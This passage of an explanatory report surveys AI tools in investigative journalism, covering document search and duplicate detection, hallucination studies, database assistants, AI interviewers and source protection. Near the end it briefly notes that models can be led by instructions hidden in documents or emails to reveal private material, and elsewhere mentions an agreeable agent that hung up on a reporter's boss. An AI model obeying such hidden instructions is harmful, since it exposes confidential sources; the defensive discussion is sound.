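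A third is a high yield for tips of any kind. It is also hard to interpret, because nobody compared these reporters with others who had only ordinary search, and some of the stories would surely have appeared anyway. All the figures come from the team that built the tool. They are also minimums, because the paper's count relies on written reports and does not classify the journalists' confidential messages. In December, Nguyen put the totals at hundreds of journalists and dozens of stories (*AI isn't just a tool. It's a team sport*, 2026).

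Reporters abandoned most leads after checking them. Many of these leads concerned living people and unproven allegations, and Nguyen and colleagues seem right to take this as a sign that the paper's standards worked. When the Times introduced the Engine, it told reporters not to trust any statistics in the tool's answers, to treat every report as fallible, and to verify each finding against the documents and add their own reporting. George Zornick, an editor at The Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that AI can overstate a person's connection to Epstein. Publishing such an overstatement can be libellous.

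Besides searching for names, reporters asked the Engine for payments that nobody had reported, timelines of contact between two people, and euphemisms in Epstein's messages. In one case the Engine compared the writing style of an anonymous document with that of emails whose author's name was visible, to try to identify the writer. Some journalists tested whether it would claim to read text under a redaction (a blacked-out passage). It answered that it had no instructions to recover such text.

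The Times has since reused the approach on seven countries' UFO files, which run to some 155,000 pages, and on confidential records from Cornell University, according to *New York Times combines newsroom AI agents in News Agent* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI drafted. In late July the newspaper combined its agents in a single interface called News Agent, which its journalists can use only after completing training in legal standards.

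### The duplicate detector

Large releases contain duplicates. The Justice Department published some pages again under new reference numbers, and the Times already had other copies from Congress and the courts. A tool meant to show what is new has to recognise duplicates, even when one scan is tilted or blurred, so the Times built a method called Diff.

Diff turns each page into a list of 449 numbers. The first 384 come from a Google model and represent the meaning of the text. The next 64 describe how the page looks. Software reduces the image to a coarse grid and records whether one cell is brighter than the next at each of 64 positions. This pattern stays the same when the resolution or brightness changes. The last number is always 1, which keeps the calculation from failing on a blank page.

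The method then measures the angle between two pages' lists. When both pages have text as well as an image, the result simplifies to this:

score = (text similarity + image similarity + 1) / 3

The Times flagged a page as a duplicate if its closest match scored 0.92 or more. The score was the average of the text similarity, the image similarity and a constant 1. A perfect match on either measure also counts as 1. The constant makes the threshold look stricter than it is, because the two similarities only have to average 0.88. Two pages with identical text, for example, qualify with an image similarity of only 0.76. Two monthly statements from one bank account share a letterhead, a layout and most of their words, so they could easily be flagged as duplicates, although one of them may record a payment that the other doesn't.

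Nguyen and colleagues checked Diff after the rush was over. They matched each of the release's 2,683,926 PDF pages with its nearest neighbour, and one person judged a sample of 400 pairs. At the threshold of 0.92, Diff caught most of the real duplicates (recall 0.86), but nearly three-quarters of its flags were wrong (precision 0.28). It had flagged 630,316 pages, so about 454,000 were flagged wrongly, roughly one in six pages of the whole release.

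The same arithmetic for the other thresholds in the paper shows why the Times couldn't simply choose a better one.

| Threshold | Pages flagged | Right | Wrong | Duplicates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 82,000 | 53,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.92 (used) | 630,000 | 176,000 | 454,000 | 29,000 |
| 0.80 | 2,682,000 | 205,000 | 2,477,000 | Almost none |

These are rounded estimates from a small sample. The paper's confidence interval for precision, 0.21 to 0.35, implies between 410,000 and 498,000 wrong flags. The annotator couldn't judge 18 per cent of the pairs, typically because a page was blank or wholly blacked out. If all of those were true duplicates, there would be about 359,000 wrong flags and about 271,000 correct ones.

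Diff could hide new pages, because the example query drops every page flagged as a duplicate. If a bank statement from April matches the one from March, a reporter's search may return only one of them, or possibly neither, since Nguyen and colleagues do not explain which page of a matched pair stays in the results. The flag did not delete anything, so reporters could still find the page with the Times's other search tools or on the department's website, but they would have had to keep looking after the Engine returned what seemed to be a full answer.

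Part of the 454,000 depends on how a duplicate is defined. The annotator counted a pair as a true duplicate only if the pages were the same in every respect that matters, so two copies of one page with different redactions count as a wrong flag. Those pairs were especially valuable in this release, because comparing them can reveal a name that a censor covered in one copy and left in another. OPB's *Powerful people, random redactions* (2026) found that one item about allegations of misconduct in Epstein's orbit appeared six times, each with different information blocked out.

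The formula does protect the most extreme case, a page so fully blacked out in one copy that software finds no text on it. That page's list of numbers has no text part, so the simplified formula no longer applies. Its highest possible score against a readable copy is 2/√6, or about 0.82, which is safely below the threshold. A page with only a name or a sentence blacked out has no such protection, because nearly all its words and appearance stay the same.

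Nguyen and colleagues justify the setting by explaining that reporters on a breaking story needed to separate new material from a mass of repeats, so catching as many duplicates as possible mattered more than avoiding false alarms. They tuned the threshold by hand as reporters commented on the quality of the answers. They also argue that many false alarms are useful, because comparing copies with different redactions reveals hidden details, one form filled in on many dates gives a timeline, and groups of similar tax records lead reporters to parts of the release they did not know about.

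The first part of that defence is reasonable for the first fortnight, when the most likely failure was that reporters would be overwhelmed by copies. The argument from feedback is weaker, because reporters will complain about seeing the same email five times but can't complain about the April statement if they never see it. Tuning the threshold by complaints will therefore tend to push it too low. The useful false alarms help only if reporters can see them, and the search that Nguyen and colleagues print hides those pages. A tool that grouped similar pages under one entry, with a count and a link to the others, would reduce the clutter with much less risk.

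### Putting the same question to every item

A reporter sometimes needs to answer a question about a whole collection of documents, such as how often a politician swears in speeches, and a search engine is little help with that. The Times has a tool for this called Cheatsheet, which looks like a spreadsheet. A reporter loads a collection with one item per row and applies "recipes", tested AI instructions that extract quotations, translate, summarise or sort each item into categories. *The New York Times’s A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, an entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes Cheatsheet and DocTools, the newspaper's in-house document platform.

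In one investigation, reporters used Cheatsheet to score more than six million words of Donald Trump's speeches for rambling, fixation and profanity. In another, they collected 525,000 images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had posted on X. One computer-vision model detected women and another detected sexual content, and the Times concluded that at least 41 per cent of the posts probably contained sexualised images of women.

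Errors affect these two results differently. For the speeches, reporters could reduce the scores to a short list of examples, read each one and throw out the bad ones. They can't correct a percentage this way, because every image the models misjudge affects the figure. Before publishing a number like that, a newsroom needs to check a random sample by hand and measure precision and recall, as the Times did with Diff. The awards entry gives no error rates, although its use of "at least" and "likely" suggests that the team had thought about them.

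The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes how BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations unit, built a system of AI agents to sift ten thousand Russian social media posts. Separate agents collected the posts, assessed them for leads and produced numerical findings. The agents measured the size of the movement, but the reporters still carried out more than a dozen interviews with current and former members of the group they were investigating, migrants and people the group had targeted.

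### How chatbots misread documents

Most newsrooms can't build an Engine and will upload their files to a commercial chatbot. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested this approach in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, using 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool that answers from uploaded files and cites them) five questions, ranging from a general request for the main arguments to a request for specific testimony with page numbers. Each tool answered the questions with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which did not accept more than 100.

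Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 per cent for both Gemini and ChatGPT and 13 per cent for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues do not report error rates by collection size. They note that Gemini and ChatGPT made errors on a question about two named documents regardless of how many other files they had, so uploading fewer files does not guarantee a faithful answer.

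Only two of NotebookLM's 15 answers contained errors, though its lead over the other tools could partly be luck. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional and attribute NotebookLM's advantage to its citations. That explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because the tools also used different models and handled the files differently. Gemini took in the whole collection at once, for example, while the other two retrieved passages from it.

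The kind of error matters more to a reporter than the rate. The tools seldom invented people or figures, but they added interpretations that the documents didn't support, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, presenting a senator's opinion about the dangers of TikTok as fact. In the worst errors, the content itself was false. For example, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

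Lost attribution is dangerous in journalism because a summary can repeat a source's words accurately while presenting an allegation as fact. If the losing bidder for the parks contract writes to the council alleging that officials wrote the tender to suit the winner, a summary might say only that "officials wrote the tender to suit the winner". A reporter who checks the citation will find nearly the same sentence in the letter and may feel reassured. To catch the error, the reporter has to ask who is making the claim and whether they would know.

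Hagar and colleagues tested the versions available to subscribers in July and August 2025, which are now several generations old. Current models probably make fewer of these errors. Checking summaries for missing attributions is still useful, because a summary reads more smoothly without them, which makes their absence harder to notice.

### Files that cannot go to a cloud service

A reporter may be unable to upload leaked documents to a commercial AI service because the documents might identify the person who leaked them. The service would hold a copy on its servers, and a court could order the company to produce it or a hacker could steal it. The alternative is a model that runs on the newsroom's own computer.

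Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested whether such models are good enough. They took three models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and compressed them to fit on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, a laptop that a small newsroom could afford.

The system works in stages and saves the output of each one so that a reporter can see where an error began. The model first outlines the collection from its opening passages, then plans five to seven lines of inquiry. It searches the files separately for each line and drafts a report in which every claim has a code linking it to the exact passage. The system then discards weak reports and finally merges the rest into a briefing. A run took two to three hours.

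Hagar and colleagues tried it on 64 articles and reports about AI's effect on the environment, and on 292 legal filings, permits and letters about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland. They checked the reports claim by claim. Their hallucination index gives minor errors one point, major errors two and critical errors three, and averages the total per report.

| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Hallucination index | Invalid citations |
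|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% |
| Qwen 3 | Golf course | 98% | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | Golf course | 100% | 1.50 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% |

Gemma ran out of memory on the planning documents for a Scottish golf course. Qwen did well on both collections, with the equivalent of one or two minor errors per report. GPT-OSS did fifteen times worse on the environmental articles than on the planning documents. Hagar and colleagues suggest that its training had included a lot about AI and the environment, so it cited facts and documents that its searches had never returned. Its training had included little about planning permission in Aberdeen, so it had to rely on the files. If they are right, investigative reporters may be safer using a small model on obscure leaked records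 than on a widely covered subject. However, the test covered only two collections, with few runs.

The table covers only the reports on each line of inquiry, not the final briefing that merges them. The briefing repeated mistakes from the reports because nothing in the system corrected them. Qwen, the most reliable model, also added two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation while merging its golf course reports. A reporter in a hurry will read the briefing first and perhaps nothing else, even though it is the least reliable part. It would be safer to read the separate reports and skip the briefing.

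The model's omissions are harder to check. In the golf course files, it concentrated on building plans and permits, their main subjects, and overlooked potentially valuable side material. In the parks case, the deputy head's surname would be a side detail in files mainly about the tender. Downloadable models have improved since, and a similar laptop could probably run a better one now, but a summary of a collection's main themes will still tend to leave out exceptions that could make a news story.

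### Questions to a database

To find out how much money a candidate raised from outside the state, a reporter has to calculate the total from thousands of rows in a table, because no document contains it. Researchers have built several tools that let reporters ask for such numbers in plain English.

DataTalk, from Stanford University, answers questions about federal campaign finance. It turns each question into a database query, runs it, and returns the result with the code and a plain-English explanation of the code. A query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. For example, a reporter who asks what a candidate "raised" may get a total that includes the candidate's own loans to the campaign, and the explanation gives them a chance to notice. According to Stanford HAI's *A Trustworthy AI Assistant for Investigative Journalists* (2025), Derek Willis, a data journalist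 who specialises in campaign finance, wrote instructions that steer the model to the right tables. Someone with comparable expertise would have to do the same for any similarly complex database, though simpler records, such as calls to a city's non-emergency line, may not need it.

In the autumn of 2024, Stanford students used DataTalk to produce three stories that local newsrooms published. One compared the donors of two candidates for a congressional seat in Hawaii. The students checked each story by hand and repeated the analysis with their own code, so the tool saved little work in confirming results, but it made it easier to find out which questions were worth that work. Cheryl Phillips, who taught the class, said the newsrooms could not otherwise have told these stories.

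Yousuf, Laxman and colleagues (2026), in *DataWeave*, built a similar tool with The Chronicle of Higher Education for the federal database on American colleges, whose column names and meanings change from year to year. Eighteen journalists and analysts used it in 298 sessions. The researchers also tested it on 400 questions with published answers, counting an answer as correct if it came within 1 per cent of the published one. The best version got 72.8 per cent right. An earlier prototype, tested on 100 of the questions, got 7 per cent right.

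The improvement is large, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong, and the questions were easier than those reporters ask. Each test question specified the measure and the year, and the researchers added a line defining which colleges to count. A reporter who asks how many graduate students there were will often leave out these details. DataWeave can ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. In the newsroom sessions, two-thirds of the follow-up steps refined an earlier question, so the journalists did not treat the first answer as final.

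Yousuf and colleagues saw errors in early prototypes including references to nonexistent columns, misread tables and misleading totals that gave no sign of trouble. A query that refers to a missing column fails, so the user notices the error, but a total that counts part-time students twice looks like any other number. DataWeave displays the query because education reporters could often spot and fix such mistakes once they saw it. The display is much less useful to a reporter who doesn't know the subject.

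With these tools, the reporter still has to think of the question. DataSTORM, from the Stanford group behind DataTalk, also automates that step. One agent proposes questions, and another writes the queries and returns the results with summary statistics. After some rounds, the system settles on a thesis and looks for evidence that supports or changes it. In *DataSTORM*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the system on a database of 1.6 million incidents of conflict and protest around the world. They gave it and OpenAI's Deep Research the topics of 20 articles by the organisation that maintains the database, without the conclusions.

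Ten people with investigative reporting experience, who averaged 13 years in journalism, compared the results. They preferred DataSTORM's thesis and angle to those of Deep Research in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, and to those of the published expert articles in 47.5 per cent. They preferred Deep Research to the expert articles in only 30 per cent. Originality was the only one of seven ratings on which the difference was statistically significant, with DataSTORM scoring 3.05 out of 5 against 2.21.

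DataSTORM's lead may come partly from its newer models, since it ran on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 while Deep Research ran on o3. The comparison with the experts is more striking, because choosing an angle takes the kind of judgement on which models and editors disagreed when they rated individual stories. But the evaluators rated newsworthiness, using criteria adapted from Galtung and Ruge's list, not whether the numbers were right.

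Consistency is a particular worry when several agents produce numbers at once. In the conflict database, one query for protesters might count only the main participants in an event while another also counts associated groups, so two figures in the same report would not be comparable. Liu and colleagues added a step that compares and aligns the queries. This raised their consistency score from 0.41 to 0.55 on a sample of ten topics, but an editor would still have plenty to check.

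In a quarter of their comments on the Deep Research reports, the evaluators complained that the reports lacked a human voice or did not make clear why the events mattered now. They praised DataSTORM for making the human consequences more concrete, but it too worked only from the database and the web, without interviewing anyone in the places it described.

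## Interviewing

To learn what a database leaves out, a reporter has to get a person to talk and then ask good questions. In the parks case, the clerk with the email shows how hard it can be to get someone to talk. The council's press officer is a better test of a reporter's questions, because answering reporters is his job. AI systems can now conduct a competent interview, but most of the evidence comes from people who had little reason to hide anything.

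### What an interviewer does

Suppose the reporter calls the press officer about the parks contract. She opens with an easy question, such as how many people sit on the panel that scores bids. This relaxes him, and because she already knows the answer from the scoring sheets, she can also tell whether he is careful with facts. She remarks on how much reading the panel must have, to show that she is listening, and then follows up on a detail he mentioned in passing.

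When she asks whether panel members have to declare their interests, he replies that the council takes its procurement rules very seriously. The reply is friendly and fluent but doesn't answer the question. She has to notice this while he is still talking, then decide whether to press him at once or return to the point ten minutes later, when he is less guarded. Before hanging up, she asks him to confirm that the panel scores each bid only once, and he does. This seems dull until the clerk shows her the email in which the deputy head asks a colleague to score the bids again.

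Reporters usually leave confrontation until late in an interview because it can end the conversation. The winning firm's director hung up as soon as the reporter asked which friend had told him about the tender. If she had opened with an accusation, she would never have learned that a friend had told him.

### Models that ask the next question

In *NewsInterview*, Spangher, Lu and colleagues (2024) sorted interviewers' moves into seven types with the help of two journalists: following up, acknowledging, verifying, challenging, moving to the next item on the plan, asking for an opinion, and asking how something fits a broader trend. They then compared how often journalists and language models made each move.

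The team started with 487,310 transcripts from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and used a model to pick out interviews in which one journalist sought information from one guest. That left 45,848 interviews, with an average of 7.5 exchanges each. Because the guests had already agreed to appear, the collection shows a lot about how journalists question people but much less about how they persuade people to talk.

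In a comparison with journalists, Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta, read the first part of an interview and wrote the next question. Acknowledgements made up about 9 per cent of the journalists' utterances, rising from 5 per cent near the start to more than 20 per cent by the end. The model made almost none. It asked too many follow-up questions and too rarely changed the subject, even when it had an outline of the interview's goals. As the conversation went on, it increasingly asked vague questions about opinions and trends.

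The missing acknowledgements may be partly an effect of the test, because the instructions asked for a question and "I see, that sounds scary" isn't one. The poor planning is harder to attribute to the test. When given the outline, the model moved to the next planned subject more often, but still significantly less often than the journalists did. Like the model, a former journalist who did the same exercise rarely reproduced the original question, matching it almost exactly 8 per cent of the time. But the journalist's question had the same motive as the original 35 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the model's.

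Spangher and colleagues also built a game to test whether models could get information from a reluctant source. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the source, with a list of facts and one of eight personalities, such as anxious, defensive or clueless. After each question, it picked out the relevant facts and rated from 1 to 5 how persuasive the interviewer had been so far. An anxious source, for example, would respond to a promise of fairness. A random draw then determined how many of the relevant facts the source revealed, and higher ratings made it likely to reveal more. The interviewer's score was the share of all the facts that it obtained.

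| Interviewer | Source withholds facts unless persuaded | Source withholds facts regardless | Source withholds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 49.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 47.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1, large | 42.6% | 45.5% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1, small | 42.4% | 48.3% | 74.9% |

The first two columns are nearly the same, so the models gained little or nothing from having a source they could win over. They lost most of their points when the source held facts back, because they often failed to recognise whether it had answered the question. The reporter had to make the same judgement when the press officer praised the council's rules.

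The scores compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how many facts a good reporter would have obtained. The simulated sources were also easier to interview than many real ones, because they withheld facts but didn't try to mislead the interviewer. All of these models are now several generations old.

A more recent newsroom trial showed the opposite fault. In 2026 Amanda Hoover, a reporter at Business Insider, built an AI agent with a cloned voice to report and write a story in her place. Reality Defender's *I Built an Agent to Do My Job* (2026), a short notice from a company that advised on the experiment, describes the agent's conversation as too stilted for real interviews. Ben Colman, the company's chief executive, found its agreeableness "more fake than the actual fake voice". According to the original article's headline, the agent also hung up on Hoover's boss.

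This was one reporter's experiment, and the notice comes from a company with an interest in fake voices. Still, it shows why counting acknowledgements is a poor way to judge an interviewer. An agent that warmly agrees with whatever it hears will score well, but it will also let the press officer believe his non-answer was good enough.

### Newer interviewers and real people

Social scientists and market researchers have tested AI interviewers far more thoroughly than newsrooms have. *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI interviewers designed by other researchers. The systems interviewed 450 people for up to half an hour each. The topics were weight management, Asian American politics and the use of AI at work. Questions appeared on a screen and could also be read aloud. Participants spoke their answers, which software transcribed for the AI interviewer.

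Repetition was the most common failure in the interviews that participants rated worst. One participant complained to a system called InterviewGPT, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question." Another system, LLMRoleplay, covered the planned topics best. It asked specific questions about each one, followed up when an answer lacked detail, and then moved on.

Both systems ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so the difference came from their instructions and the software around the model. A newsroom could therefore fix at least part of the weak planning seen in 2024 by designing its interviewer better. Reporters sometimes have to repeat a question, though, when the reply is evasive, such as "We take our rules very seriously." A rule against repetition would not distinguish that reply from a direct answer such as "No," which an interviewer should accept.

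Participants who disliked a question often did not say so in the conversation. They could press a button that reported the question and instructed the AI interviewer to change its line of questioning. But when people who found discrimination hard to discuss said so only in the survey afterwards, the interviewer had no warning and was more likely to keep probing. It worked from transcripts, so it couldn't hear hesitation. Ivey and colleagues also built simulated participants as a cheaper way to test such systems, and these tended to state their discomfort outright. An interviewer trained only on simulated participants will learn to rely on explicit complaints, which real people may never make.

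The simulated participants' behaviour otherwise predicted the human results well, with an average correlation of 0.86 across twelve measures. But Ivey and colleagues left hostile interviewees out of the simulation because such people are complex, high-stakes and relatively rare. Although they are rare among volunteers earning $15 an hour, a reporter working on a corruption story may meet several in a day.

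None of those 450 people spoke to a human interviewer. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI interviewers with 41 university students, who typed answers to questions about times they had needed help with their studies. Each student was randomly assigned to either a trained but non-expert human interviewer in the next room or a small language model running on the researchers' own machine.

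The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the humans 14, mainly because the AI took three seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39. It collected 65 per cent more text in about the same time. Individual answers to the humans were longer, at 150 characters against 112, though with so few students this could be chance. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, averaging 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the humans. The study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points.

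This result should encourage a sociologist who wants material from a thousand students, since the model was tiny by current standards. The result is less relevant to reporting, because a reporter doesn't need 65 per cent more text if the shorter interview contains the one fact the story needs. The typed format also removed the humans' voices and faces, and Guven and colleagues warn that the result doesn't apply to expert interviewers.

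Skipped questions and malfunctions matter more to a newsroom than the averages. Five students skipped a total of 22 questions, and all five were being interviewed by the AI. On the first day the AI malfunctioned, repeating questions and in one case producing long irrelevant passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and repaired the system. A reporter who gets only one call with a council official can't discard a failed interview.

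In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), 46 adults completed an hour-long AI interview and then responded to 25 dilemmas. Follow-up questions tailored to each person's answers helped a model infer personality, but they were no better than fixed ones for predicting what the person would decide. Reporters interviewing a candidate for mayor mostly want to know what the candidate would decide. The study didn't include a human interviewer, who might have done no better.

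### Job applicants and officials

The largest test of AI interviewing took place in recruitment. Between March and June 2025, a recruiting firm in the Philippines received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. The agent identified itself as AI at the start of the call. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and made the hiring decisions.

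*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that 9.73 per cent of applicants in the AI-interview group received job offers, against 8.70 per cent in the human-interview group, and that more of them started work and stayed for at least a month. Recruiters knew which applicants the AI had interviewed and gave them higher interview scores than those they had interviewed themselves, so the higher offer rate may partly reflect how recruiters score. More convincing evidence comes from the applicants who accepted an offer, among whom those from the AI group were 6 per cent more likely to start work and 6 per cent more likely to be there a month later.

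The AI did well partly because it covered more of the required topics on average and varied less than the recruiters did. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision of *Voice AI in Firms* concludes that automation helps most when an organisation spreads the same task across many workers, whose differences make the results harder to compare. Some reporting fits that description. If a newspaper wanted to ask every care home in a county how many nurses were on duty last Sunday, a voice agent could ask each one in the same way, and a reporter could call back those with odd answers. But the interview with the deputy head of purchasing happens once, and nobody can write its most important question until he has said something that doesn't fit the documents.

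The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the evidence comes from one firm, one country and one kind of job. The applicants' motives limit its relevance to journalism even more, because applicants want the interviewer to learn as much as possible about their experience and lose the job if they stay silent. Even so, 5 per cent ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected another 7 per cent of calls.

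An official with something to hide may be harmed by any true answer, and silence usually harms him less. The paid volunteers and the students had no such stake in their answers, and their incentives were nearly the opposite of his. A reporter has to make evasion uncomfortable for the official by knowing the documents well enough to contradict him and by making clear that the story will record his refusal to answer.

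When the Philippine firm offered a choice, 78 per cent of applicants picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores than those who chose a person. The AI called applicants who hadn't chosen in time and explained the process, which may have raised the figure. But if weaker applicants picked the interviewer they expected to be easier, an official offered the same choice would probably do so too.

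A late borrower's motives are closer to the official's, because the borrower would rather not cooperate with a debt collector. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment at a Chinese lender, in which AI called some late borrowers for the first few days while people called the others. In the first call that each borrower answered on the first day, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI. The AI's conversations were also 31 seconds shorter, although borrowers were no more likely to hang up in the first ten seconds. Borrowers who promised an AI that they would repay were also less likely to keep their promise.

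Human callers took over all the debts on the sixth day and closed most of the gap in repayments, but a small part of it remained a year later. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to be late with subsequent payments. If sources react the same way, they may cooperate less with a reporter after an AI agent has made the first call.

These callers date from around 2021, before chatbots such as ChatGPT, and current voice agents converse far better. But Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to a machine and less ashamed in front of one, and better conversation might not change that. The experiment measured whether people would pay. Nobody has shown that the same holds for telling the truth, but an official who finds it easy to break a promise to a machine may also find it easy to mislead one.

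### Do people tell machines more?

People may also admit things to software that they would be embarrassed to tell another person. According to *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), years of survey research suggest that people can be more forthcoming on sensitive topics with an automated questionnaire than with a human interviewer. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one on subjects such as money, crime and violence, though most of these were equally comfortable with both. No respondent preferred the AI in the first round of the survey, and six did in the second.

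The reporter Evan Ratliff gave an AI clone of himself a list of questions and had it interview the head of a technology company. The Boston Globe's *I’m starting to think AI can do my job after all* quotes Ratliff as saying that the man was "a little more forthcoming with the AI than he was with me". Ratliff thinks people may be more intimate when they don't feel that anyone is there. But this interviewee works in AI voice technology, so he was unusually likely to enjoy talking to the clone and had a commercial reason to make it look good.

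For *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with being asked whether they saw or heard things that others did not. Some imagined a doctor in the room, some a doctor typing, and some a chatbot, all with the same script. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor typing and 3.85 for the chatbot. People did not feel significantly less inhibited with the chatbot either.

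The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room was statistically significant, but the gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor was not. The second comparison isolates the effect of the machine, but participants with the typing doctor also tended to think they had chatted with a machine. They averaged 5.12 out of 7 in agreement, compared with 5.92 for the chatbot group. The study is therefore decent evidence that people would rather confide in a doctor face to face, but weak evidence about whether they mind a machine. It also measured what people thought they would do in an imagined conversation.

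*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* reports that people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after emotional conversations, but only when they believed the AI was human. The AI's replies contained more personal disclosure, and people felt closer to partners who shared more about themselves. A newsroom can't honestly use either advantage, because it would have to lie about who was asking and let the agent make up personal experiences. Disclosing that a caller is AI can also reduce sales. Choi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient humans did, but their success rate fell by 80 per cent when they identified themselves as AI at the start of the call.

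The survey findings also depend on anonymity, which most news sources don't have. A survey respondent who admits to a crime normally isn't named. An AI interviewer could bring the same benefit to a newspaper that wanted hundreds of anonymous accounts of, say, harassment at work, provided that it kept the answers secure. But an ordinary interview is for publication, often under the person's name. The clerk in the purchasing office was afraid of losing her job, not of the reporter's judgment, so an interviewer incapable of judging her would not have reduced her fear.

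## Cultivating sources

Cultivating a source means building a relationship over time so that a person will share information, often at some risk. A clerk in a purchasing office, for example, might show a reporter an email because the two have known each other for three years. Most of the work is routine, such as calling on a day with no story, quoting the person accurately, and warning them the night before an awkward article comes out. Fluent prose and good questions help an AI system less here than anywhere else in reporting, because the other person can choose not to reply.

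### Who leads the dance

Sources give reporters information because they want publicity, revenge or a clear conscience. In *Deciding What's News* (1979), his book on the national newsrooms he had observed, Herbert Gans compared the relationship to a dance in which "more often than not, sources do the leading". By his account, a source's access to the news depended on the source's incentives, power, ability to supply suitable material, and geographical and social closeness to journalists. Reporters short of time also went back to people who had been useful before.

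All of this favours officials. In *Reporters and Officials* (1973), Leon Sigal found that nearly three-quarters of the sources in front-page stories were American or foreign government officials. The council's press officer does well on all four of Gans's measures. The clerk has no power, no practice in talking to reporters and a strong reason to keep quiet, so a reporter who wants her email has to take the initiative, years in advance. An AI agent might therefore get information from the press officer but not from the clerk.

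Gans also thought that regular contact had a drawback. Beat reporters and their sources come to owe each other favours, and a reporter who needs the police chief next week may go easy on him today. An AI agent has no friendship to protect, which is an advantage, but its publisher would still want the police to keep answering questions and could instruct the agent to be just as gentle.

The clerk would also insist that the paper not name her. Matt Carlson's *On the Condition of Anonymity* (2011) examines how this arrangement affects readers. They can no longer judge the source themselves, so they have to trust the outlet that the source exists, knows the facts and has no motive that should disqualify the claim. Carlson studied cases in which that trust failed, including the reporting by The New York Times and The Washington Post before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Anonymity protected people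 who were promoting a war as well as people with something to lose. Readers of an AI-written article with an unnamed source need to know who is vouching for that source.

### A record of keeping promises

The clerk trusted the reporter because of her record of accuracy and discretion. In principle, an AI agent could build such a record too. It could quote people correctly for three years, remember every conversation, and always have time to return calls.

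But an agent's name costs nothing to replace. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), analysed what happens when people can start again under a new name for free. A bad record no longer follows anyone, so it makes sense to distrust every newcomer, including the honest ones. A reporter usually has one name and one career. By contrast, Kate Knibbs of WIRED traced three AI agents that were working as freelance journalists to one human creator, according to Pachal (2026), in *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*. A fictional reporter called "Dr." Aria Bloom has lost the doctorate and now appears as an "AI Research Agent", in a case that the journalist Alberto Puliafito describes in a passage quoted by Tameez (2026), in *Who answers for an AI journalist?*

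Sources could trust an AI agent because of its publisher's reputation. People have trusted organisations with dangerous secrets without knowing any reporter there. Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who leaked hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010, first tried The Washington Post and The New York Times, then began sending the files to WikiLeaks, which was known for publishing leaks, through its website.

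Manning also told the court-martial in 2013 about almost daily online chats with someone at WikiLeaks, which complicates the example. Manning knew this person only by a screen name, felt a friendship was developing, and later thought it had been artificial. A current chatbot could probably have held those conversations. But Manning might have stopped after learning it was a chatbot, and a newsroom that hid this would be abusing the source it was supposed to protect.

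### Keeping a secret

A reporter can keep a source's name out of her notes, phone and emails by memorizing it. An AI agent retains only what its software has stored between conversations, so to remember the source, it needs the name, or something that leads to it, in a file.

An agent that corresponds with strangers also has to keep its sources' identities secret from them. Language models act on instructions in the text they read, and people have repeatedly got them to reveal private material by hiding instructions in a document or an email. A publisher could protect source files reasonably well by keeping them away from any agent that answers the public and running the model on its own computer. Those measures help less with the harder task of noticing when a quotation would identify a source. If a clerk leaks an email that only three people received, for example, quoting one odd phrase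 from it could be enough. An agent might be good at noticing this if it knew who had received the email, but often nobody has written that down.

### Subpoenas and chat records

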